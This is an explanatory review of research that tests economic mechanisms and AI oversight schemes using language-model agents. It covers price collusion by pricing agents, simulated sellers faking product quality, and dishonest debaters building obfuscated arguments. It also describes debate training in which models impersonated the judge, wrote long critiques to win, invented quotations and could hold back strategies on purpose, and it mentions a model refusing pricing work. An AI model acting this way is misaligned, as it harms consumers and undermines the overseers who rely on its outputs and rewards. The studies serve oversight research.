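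When agents reply in free text, a program has to interpret the replies, and its errors could make a scheme look exploitable when it isn't, or hide a real exploit. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, pairs of agents bargained over two goods. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was first counted as reaching a deal in 70% of trials. After the researchers fixed the program that detected acceptances, a new run gave 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were really agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. In one of the two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In an auction experiment, the program initially took the first number in each reply as the bid, even when it was only a step number in the model's reasoning.

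### Sellers who say they will cheat

In Lei and colleagues' market, a high-quality product costs a seller $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. The platform sets the prices, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. An honest seller earns $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6, and its buyer loses $4. Only the seller's public rating is meant to discourage this.

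In every round, the researchers asked each seller how it would act in five situations where reputation systems are known to be weak. Each question offered one exploitative answer and one honest one. The simulator kept these questions out of the sellers' memory so that they wouldn't affect later play.

| Situation | Chose the exploitative answer |
|---|---|
| This is the last round | 100% |
| Bad reviews could be wiped by re-entering under a new identity | 63% |
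| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about the seller | 43% |
| Cutting prices would build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings take time to appear | 16% |

These figures measure answers to leading questions. The last-round question is whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize profit", which is the only goal in its instructions. Every seller reads in the re-entry question that it has many bad reviews because of past fraud, even if it has never cheated. The question about cutting prices describes something sellers can't do, since the platform sets the prices.

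The sellers' actions were much less dramatic. About 26% of the products they listed were fakes (low-quality products advertised as high-quality). Sellers re-entered under a new identity 10.6 times per run, about once per seller. In a separate comparison, the researchers report 45.8 fakes per run for a market with only ratings, against 131.6 in the first set of figures, so even the amount of actual cheating is uncertain.

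The last round is the clearest test, because every seller had said it would switch to low quality then. In Lei and colleagues' per-round averages for the second comparison, the ten sellers together made only about 10 to 13 low-quality products per round from the second round on, although their budgets would have covered 90. They made at least 13 high-quality products in every round, including the last. Most of the planned defection did not happen, at least in those runs.

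Sellers did re-enter the market, but this wasn't really an exploit. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating, so a seller gained nothing by getting a clean record.

The simulation is more convincing as a comparison of two sets of rules. In the second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and proved it false. A seller who puts a deposit on a fake earns $6 if no buyer challenges it and loses $2 if one does. If buyers challenge a share p of such fakes, the seller earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honest selling once p exceeds a quarter. Fakes fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and sellers and buyers both did better. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because each version was run only five times, but the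 drop in fakes is about three times its standard error.

### High prices without an agreement

Fish and colleagues studied whether pricing agents keep prices high when nobody has asked them to. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each of 300 periods, both firms set a price, and the first firm's sales are:

units sold = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

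Here p₁ is the firm's own price and p₂ is its rival's. The cheaper firm sells more, and some customers buy from neither. If the firms competed only once, each would charge 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 22.3. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each.

The agents don't know this formula and can communicate only through their prices. Their prompt is to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. GPT-4 agents were run 21 times with each of two versions of this prompt. One version repeats that profit comes first. The other encourages experiments and includes the point that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. They were higher still with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

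The agents' notes suggest a reason, since some contained warnings against starting a price war, especially with the profit prompt. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose again. The warning raised its price by 0.039 on average, while notes recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. This is much better evidence about motives than the answer to a hypothetical question, because it shows that the written reasoning changes what the agent does. But both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

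It is less clear that fear of punishment is justified. If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, that firm's profit for the period rises from 33.8 to about 41, so the rival would have to respond harshly to deter the cut. Fish and colleagues estimate that, with the profit prompt, an agent lowers its next price by only about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its rival cuts, though the effect builds up somewhat over time. If a rival responded that mildly to a permanent cut to 1.66, the firm that cut would still earn about 39 per period. Agents may respond much more harshly to large cuts than to the ordinary price changes behind this estimate. If they do not, they are keeping prices high partly because they miss a profitable opportunity to undercut.

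Customers pay too much either way, but the distinction matters for predicting whether high prices would last. Fish and colleagues tested every pairing of the two prompts, so the prompts can be treated as strategies in a payoff table. When the firms used different prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. If firms copied whichever prompt seemed to do better, the highest prices might not last. That wouldn't restore competition, however, because prices also stayed well above 1.47 when both firms used the undercutting prompt.

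In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded by sending each other messages.

### Do agents report their preferences truthfully?

Collusion and fake products are exploits that the rules fail to prevent. Other schemes aim to make honesty the best strategy, and simulations can check whether language models recognise this. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested five ways of assigning five applicants to five places, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each applicant knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking of the places, which didn't have to be truthful. It ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of preferences and scenario.

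The standard rule is deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to their favourite place first, and each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far, so nobody gains by lying about their preferences. An adjusted version gives some applicants better places, but applicants can occasionally gain by lying. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns choosing in a random order, and again nobody gains by lying.

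| Rule | Truthful rankings, language models | Truthful rankings, people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows compare similar markets, and the researchers used the instructions from the human experiment. The human figures in the last row come from other experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is rougher.

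The models ranked the first two rules in the opposite order from people and were more truthful than people under both. Anyone using them to simulate a human market would therefore favour the wrong rule and underestimate how much people lie.

The models often lied under the Boston mechanism, an older school-choice rule that makes every acceptance final immediately. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. Agents that misreported under this rule often got a better place, but their lies often backfired under the adjusted rule, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped. A high rate of misreporting can therefore mean that agents have found an exploit or that they are confused, and a designer has to look at payoffs to tell which.

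The auction experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* shows the same problem. Three agents made sealed bids for one item, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, which makes it optimal to bid one's true value. Llama 4 Scout's winning bids matched its true value in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one of 30. The smaller model's agents gained nothing from this imprecision, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. It was worth 90 to that bidder and 65 to the next, and the smaller model's winning bids all fell between 75 and 100. If the others bid roughly what the item was worth to them, any of those bids would have won at the same price. With closer values, the same imprecision could have cost the agents money.

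### How much depends on the prompt and the model

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a conclusion. Fish and colleagues also ran a repeated auction in which two bidders valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. The agents kept 11.5% of the item's value on average when the prompt mentioned that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and only 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often. Both statements are obviously true, but a regulator who tried only the second prompt would have concluded that the auction was almost perfectly competitive.

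Instructions can also have effects that economic theory wouldn't predict. Agents that care less about the future should find collusion harder to sustain, because punishment comes later. But when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, prices stayed at about 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

Lei and colleagues tried to tempt their sellers with messages about rising platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan. In the market with only ratings, fakes fell from 45.8 per run to between 7 and 10, so a designer who expected financial pressure to expose more cheating would have seen less. The messages didn't change what sellers paid or earned. They also may not have caused the drop, because the researchers had opened a channel for sellers to talk to each other as well.

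In the matching study, agents were less truthful when the applicants were job seekers than when they were students or parents, although the underlying problem was identical. The share of efficient outcomes was 60% in the job market and 67% in the other two settings. The results also depended on the model. One of the rules, top trading cycles, lets applicants trade their priorities and makes honesty optimal. Gemini was still less truthful under this rule than under the adjusted rule, while GPT-5.2 was mostly more truthful under it.

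The finding about high prices has held up better. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, both well above the competitive level. They had earlier also found high prices when demand varied at random and when one firm's product was better. An exploit that appears across such variations deserves far more attention than one that depends on a single sentence in the prompt.

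All this makes testing expensive. These studies mostly ran each version between five and a hundred times, partly because large models cost money to run. A designer with a limited budget would often learn more from running ten prompts ten times each than from running one prompt a hundred times.

### Finding an exploit or remembering it

Language models are trained on text about auctions, cartels and fake reviews. Some agents in the matching study named the rule they were facing and its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. Their success in manipulating the Boston mechanism may partly reflect how much people have written about it. They did badly under the adjusted rule, which is newer and harder to manipulate.

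The matching researchers see this as an advantage because, if designers publish clear explanations of why honesty is the best strategy under their rules, future models may read them and act honestly. Fish and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that models might learn to keep prices high by reading court cases and academic papers about collusion, perhaps including their own paper.

Recall from training data is a serious problem if the aim is to find out whether simulated agents would discover an unknown exploit in a new scheme. A designer can partly check for it by changing the names and details of a familiar scheme, or by planting loopholes in invented ones, as Liu and colleagues did with their fictional regulations. Recall isn't a flaw if the aim is to predict how a deployed model will behave, because that model will have been trained on the same material.

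Lei and colleagues' market comes close to a planted test because the researchers built in known weaknesses. But they also revealed the most important exploits in the prompt. They told sellers that any quality could be advertised, showed them the profit from selling a fake, and listed re-entry among the available actions. The sellers chose these exploits without being ordered to, which is informative about their behaviour, but they didn't have to discover them.

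### Agents that cheat too little

Even with that help, the sellers missed the most profitable strategy. A seller could spend its whole $18 budget on nine low-quality products, advertise them all as high-quality, and earn $54 a round. Since everything sold regardless of ratings, this was the best strategy in every round. Ten sellers using it for ten rounds would have made $5,400. The simulated sellers made $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have earned by making only high-quality products and selling them honestly.

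One possible explanation is that models trained to be helpful and honest are reluctant to cheat. Another is that the prompt said a better rating might attract more buyers and some products might not sell, which made holding back reasonable at first. But sellers could have learned otherwise from their own sales, and in the last round they had no future ratings to protect. Whatever the reason, the amount of cheating is a poor guide to how much the rules reward it.

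Some models refuse to play. When Fish and colleagues tested Claude 2.1 as the only seller in a market, it stopped in two of three runs, and its stated reason was discomfort with giving pricing advice that might take advantage of consumers. Of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the best price, so they used it for the main experiment. This was a sensible precaution, because testing an agent that can't price well without a competitor won't reveal much about collusion.

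In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in one of 24 trials. The researchers suspect that the small model couldn't coordinate within six rounds. They also found that their program gave the same instructions in versions of the experiment that were meant to differ. They sensibly report the result as a failed test rather than as evidence about the rules.

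Asking a model about its intentions doesn't solve the problem, because its answers can overstate or understate how badly it will behave. Lei and colleagues' sellers cheated less than they had said they would. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no, but pricing agents based on GPT-4 kept prices high. A tester who wants to know how much a scheme can be exploited should instead instruct or train some agents to exploit it as hard as they can, and run them alongside agents with ordinary instructions. The ordinary agents show what is likely to happen by default, and the others give a better lower bound on how much exploitation is possible.

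### Simulating people or simulating deployed models

Comparisons with people give mixed results. Lei and colleagues argue that their market is realistic because an earlier experiment with human buyers also found that sellers cheated when only ratings restrained them, and cheated less when they had to back their claims with deposits. But the sellers in that experiment were also language models, so it supports the finding about deposits when the buyers are human but provides little evidence about human sellers. Lei and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of eBay, which found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. This is better evidence for cheating near the end, though it matches what the simulated sellers said about the last round more closely than what they did.

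Field evidence on pricing is also indirect. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. That fits their simulation, but the firms may have used programs quite different from the simulated ones, and adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

When a scheme's participants will be language models, it hardly matters whether the simulated agents resemble people. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. A regulator could test the same models that firms will use, which was never possible with the human bidders in spectrum auctions. Developers testing an oversight scheme are in an even better position because they control the model, its instructions and its memory. They can also replay a decision after changing one sentence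 of the agent's notes, as Fish and colleagues did.

This advantage lasts only while the test matches what is deployed. Firms write their own prompts, so a simulation that uses one prompt for everyone may get the market wrong even with the right model. Developers also replace models within months. High prices persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, more than two years after the first experiments, but truthful bidding differed completely between two Llama models in the same auction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* warns that a company could change the incentives in all its automated negotiations by upgrading the model, and nothing in the rules would reveal the change. Designers should keep the simulator after launch and rerun the tests before each new model takes part.

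## Tests of debate protocols

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in which a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a debater that wins by exposing a lie gains 1 and the liar loses 1. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, they can't both profit from a shared trick, as two checkers can when they both mark the longest answers "faulty".

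Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed, which a human can check without reading the program.

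Irving and his co-authors also proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too complex to work out alone.

### People playing to win

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which both the debaters and the judges were people. The questions were physics problems on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers recruited judges online and kept those who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block each one.

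| How a dishonest debater could win | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims, and each round takes up one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together mislead | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use ambiguous words and choose their meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement |
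| Return to the same question for ever | Choosing what to debate next costs part of a debater's score |
| Overstate how certain a claim is | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

In the human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer in place of a saved copy of the debater, because a person can't be copied.

A numerical example illustrates the last repair. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the debater who gave the truth the higher probability wins, one who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100, on average. If each debater's score is instead the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the accurate debater scores higher, averaging −0.098 against −0.184 for the overconfident one.

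### Flaws that neither debater can find

The team could not fix one exploit, the obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Exactly one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Splitting each assertion the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

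The opponent may be certain that F is false and still lose. For example, a quick test shows that the very large number RSA-2048 is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work, because the opponent could explain to the judge why factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried by their physics questions. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied, and they saw no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones. A judge who rejected every long argument would reject many true ones, because honest arguments were long too. Two of them already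 contained about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

This is good evidence that people can build such arguments, but weaker evidence that experts can't refute them. A reply below the post acknowledges that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The arguments were also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many simpler tricks.

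Researchers had raised the general problem in theory several years earlier. The human debates showed that a dishonest debater could often create it in ordinary language. The original proof did not cover the exploit because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make them wrong.

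### Prover-estimator debate

One response is *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras present protocols where an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The drawback is that debaters must write out the entire argument in a form a human could judge. For the software example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

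Prover-estimator debate goes back to examining only a small part of the argument, but makes the opponent's job easier. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, tries to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely "yes" is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
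2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to draw a random set of true and false subclaims and works out whether the original claim would follow. Alice gains if the result goes the way she bet.
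5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict settles Alice's final bet.

Alice's reward for a bet is:

reward = stake × bet × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The bet is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

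Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too high, with a stake of 1, she gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 nine times in ten, so she earns nothing on average. Under the older rules, Bob lost unless he found the flaw. Under the newer rules, Alice can expect to profit from her bets only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

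### What the proof requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this game. In these equilibria, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays a best response.

The main condition is stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For the earlier claim that most papers support an assumption, when two thirds do, ρ is 4, because at least a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn it. But for an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. Bob can defeat such an argument by slightly doubting every step, even if it is correct. The designers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones,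 so it errs on the side of rejecting them.

Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion her argument raises, and she can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof's bound on Bob's computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims, and going from three to four multiplies it by about 11.

Even when all this holds, the guaranteed reward for honesty can be tiny. With d levels of subclaims, the proof guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least:

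1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

For ρ = 4, the guaranteed advantage is 1/256 with three levels and 1/4,096 with five. If payoffs typically vary by about 0.5 from one debate to the next, detecting an advantage of that size would take about 65,000 debates with three levels and 17 million with five. The real advantage may be larger, but a training process could easily miss a signal this weak.

An earlier version of the proof had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are listed as additional authors on the July 2026 revision.

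The new protocol may also allow an old exploit again. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that it has no cross-examination, so a debater might define a term differently from one subclaim to the next. Barnes and Christiano's team had introduced cross-examination to stop this kind of ambiguity.

### Agents that did not learn the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained Bob on the stronger models' verdicts on individual subclaims, and trained Alice with reinforcement learning.

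Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the starting model's. Runs with three and eight billion parameters did no better, with Bob's errors fluctuating widely and Alice's reward staying near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage.

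The data don't support the abstract's claim that agents settle into strategies exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, because an agent that has hardly changed has not learned to exploit anything. Training was also very short. The smallest model trained for up to 100 rounds, and Alice was updated only every fifth round, so she had at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory and how models learn, but small models, shallow debates or noisy verdicts, which they list among their limitations, could each explain it. They also did not measure obfuscation.

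The test is therefore inconclusive about exploits, but it does show that a protocol backed by a proof can be hard to train, at least with small models. Guan and Hou sensibly propose to fix the verdicts first, then train Bob until his probabilities are accurate, and only then test arguments with hidden flaws.

### Does lying pay?

Prompted models avoid the training problem, because a tester can simply tell them to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their benchmark for oversight protocols this way. Most earlier tests of debate measured how often the judge was right. The benchmark instead measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

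agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the equivalent probability for the false answer. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. The agent then gets a higher reward for arguing for the true answer, even though the judge is more likely than not to give the false answer when an agent argues for it.

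For their results, the researchers used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)).

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between p(true) and p(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge decides without help | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one side's argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Judge questions one side's advocate, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

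Debate performed best, but only modestly better than leaving the judge unaided. The judge was far easier to mislead when it questioned a lone advocate. The experiment used only 100 grade-school maths problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. Adding turns to the debates made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were simple.

The agent score difference amounts to a payoff table with two strategies, honest argument and the lies that a prompted model happens to produce. A model trained to win might lie much better. A positive average also doesn't mean that honesty always scores higher, since an agent that could tell when the judge was gullible could lie only then. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

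### Judges that check the wrong facts

Letting a judge check facts can make debate work worse. In a test with 106 questions about invented worlds, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. Only the debaters could read the description of the world, but the judge could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about it. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

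| Questions allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge's new mistakes mostly came from checking a true statement by the honest debater and getting a wrong or misleading "no". The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument.

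The increase for the larger judge is too big to plausibly be due to chance, but the smaller judge's difference between no questions and one could easily be. The 0.0% comes from only 39 debates, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Nobody had trained the dishonest debater to exploit the fact-checking. A dishonest debater that deliberately made true but irrelevant statements would probably win more often.

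Human judges may not make the same mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in front of people and weaker models. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. When a single advocate argued for one side, the share barely changed, from 51% to 49%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Designers who use a model in place of human judges could therefore reject a protocol that would have helped people. The debaters were only prompted, so the study provides little evidence about how well either kind of judge would resist a debater trained to win.

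### Training debaters to win

Training is a more demanding test, because it searches for whatever persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions where the judge could see only the passages that debaters quoted. The strongest evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

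In the debate version, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. One model plays both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, so they could see when the rewards did not match the truth.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy soon began to fall while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, this behaviour did not appear in late training, and her accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when an automatic checker rewarded correct answers directly. The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because in fields without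 known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

But Bob exploited the judge too, by writing longer critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

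Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. In one version, Bob was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and nitpicked the wording of problems. A second prompt, for the strongest evidence against Alice, led to the same behaviour. Tests with prompted agents can therefore mislead, since Bob's behaviour here depended largely on the reward rather than the prompt.

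The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and improved her solutions, but she also became more aggressive, writing in capital letters and making accusations. Alice's accuracy still improved despite Bob's bluffs, so the protocol can tolerate some bluffing if the aim is to train Alice to solve problems, but not if people will rely on the verdicts or read the critiques.

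Other teams have had less success. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the tasks were too easy for the model, leaving it less to learn about solving or criticising problems. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

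Debate therefore looks promising for maths, where a flawed step is often easy to point out. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to spot in subjective fields. Their critic also found the length exploit although nobody had planned to look for it. This suggests that any test of a debate protocol should include a short training run.

### Tiny agents on graphs of claims

Training large models to compare thousands of protocols is too expensive. Synthetic scalable oversight, an alternative proposed in 2026, replaces the language models with tiny neural networks and the subject matter with a random graph.

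Its developers have tried it on a simulation of mathematicians working together. The simulation uses a graph in which each node stands for a claim that a theorem is true or false, and each link shows how much easier one proof would make another. Agents see only part of the graph. They can try to prove claims, propose new ones, estimate which are true, and publish what they find. A good reward scheme gets them to settle certain target theorems quickly.

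The agents have fewer than 10,000 parameters, so dozens of complete training runs take minutes on a single machine with eight graphics processors. This speed let the developers search about 4,000 reward schemes automatically. The best one beat three hand-written schemes: a shared reward for each target, a prediction market, and a reward for any proof. The winning scheme is a small neural network, and the developers have not yet worked out why it does well, so it would be hard to inspect for exploits.

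The results depend heavily on which theorems the graph contains. Libraries of formal mathematics contain only theorems that someone thought worth keeping. In a graph modelled on them, paying agents for any proof looks like a good scheme, because almost every proof is useful. Real agents could collect the same payments by proving any number of trivial theorems, but the simulation can't show this unless its graph includes such theorems.

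So far, there are only proposals for simulating debate. The simplest uses a graph in which the nodes are claims and the links show how the judge thinks they bear on each other. Two debaters take turns revealing claims, and the judge works out how likely the disputed claim is from those revealed so far. The correct answer is defined as whatever the judge would conclude after seeing the whole graph.

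This version would miss both of the most important exploits found so far. The simulated judge can go wrong only by not seeing enough claims, so a critic could not win just by writing at length. Both debaters see the entire graph, so neither could hide a flaw from the other, and obfuscated arguments could not arise. The developers mention that they could limit what the debaters know, which might allow such arguments. Testers would still have to add the judge's biases by hand, and they can add only biases that someone has already noticed.

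The developers suggest checking whether synthetic debates rank protocols in the same order as natural-language debates do, on questions with known answers. That would be a sensible first step, but the existing natural-language rankings come largely from prompted debaters, so a simulation could reproduce them perfectly and still misrank protocols for trained debaters.

### The equilibrium that a safety argument needs

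Buhl and colleagues set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. Their example is a system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The first step in their argument is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium over all possible policies, including ones never tried in training.

Existing tests fall well short of this. Kenton and colleagues pitted versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. After about 40% of training, neither seemed to be improving consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling. This is reasonable evidence that learning had stabilized, but every opponent came from the same training run. As with the Go programs, a separately trained attacker might still find a weakness that both sides shared.

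A capable model might also avoid certain strategies on purpose. If a debater never tries a good counterargument, training can't reinforce it, and the debate looks settled when it isn't. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably, and they don't think developers could currently make a strong safety argument based on debate.

One test they suggest, which developers could run now, is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward drops sharply, Bob had been missing profitable strategies and the game was not in equilibrium. If it doesn't drop, that is some evidence of equilibrium, but only as strong as Bob's search for better strategies. A Bob who was holding back could also keep doing so during the extra training.

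Even a true equilibrium would only limit how often the system is wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to settings where a few errors can't cause a disaster, and assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. In their example, the research system works in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets, and the company keeps training the system while it is in use.

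## Tests of reward schemes

Testing a fixed reward model that scores a single AI system is simpler than testing debate, because no opponent adapts. The designers have an agent that needs little compute maximize its score, and they periodically judge its outputs by a measure they trust more, such as human ratings or an answer key. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted measure falls, the agent is probably exploiting the reward. This pattern appeared when Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without an opponent.

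### A model that stands in for people

Testing a reward scheme takes many human ratings, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised versions of GPT-3 against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses were really improving.

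The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the agent writes n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which requires no training. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

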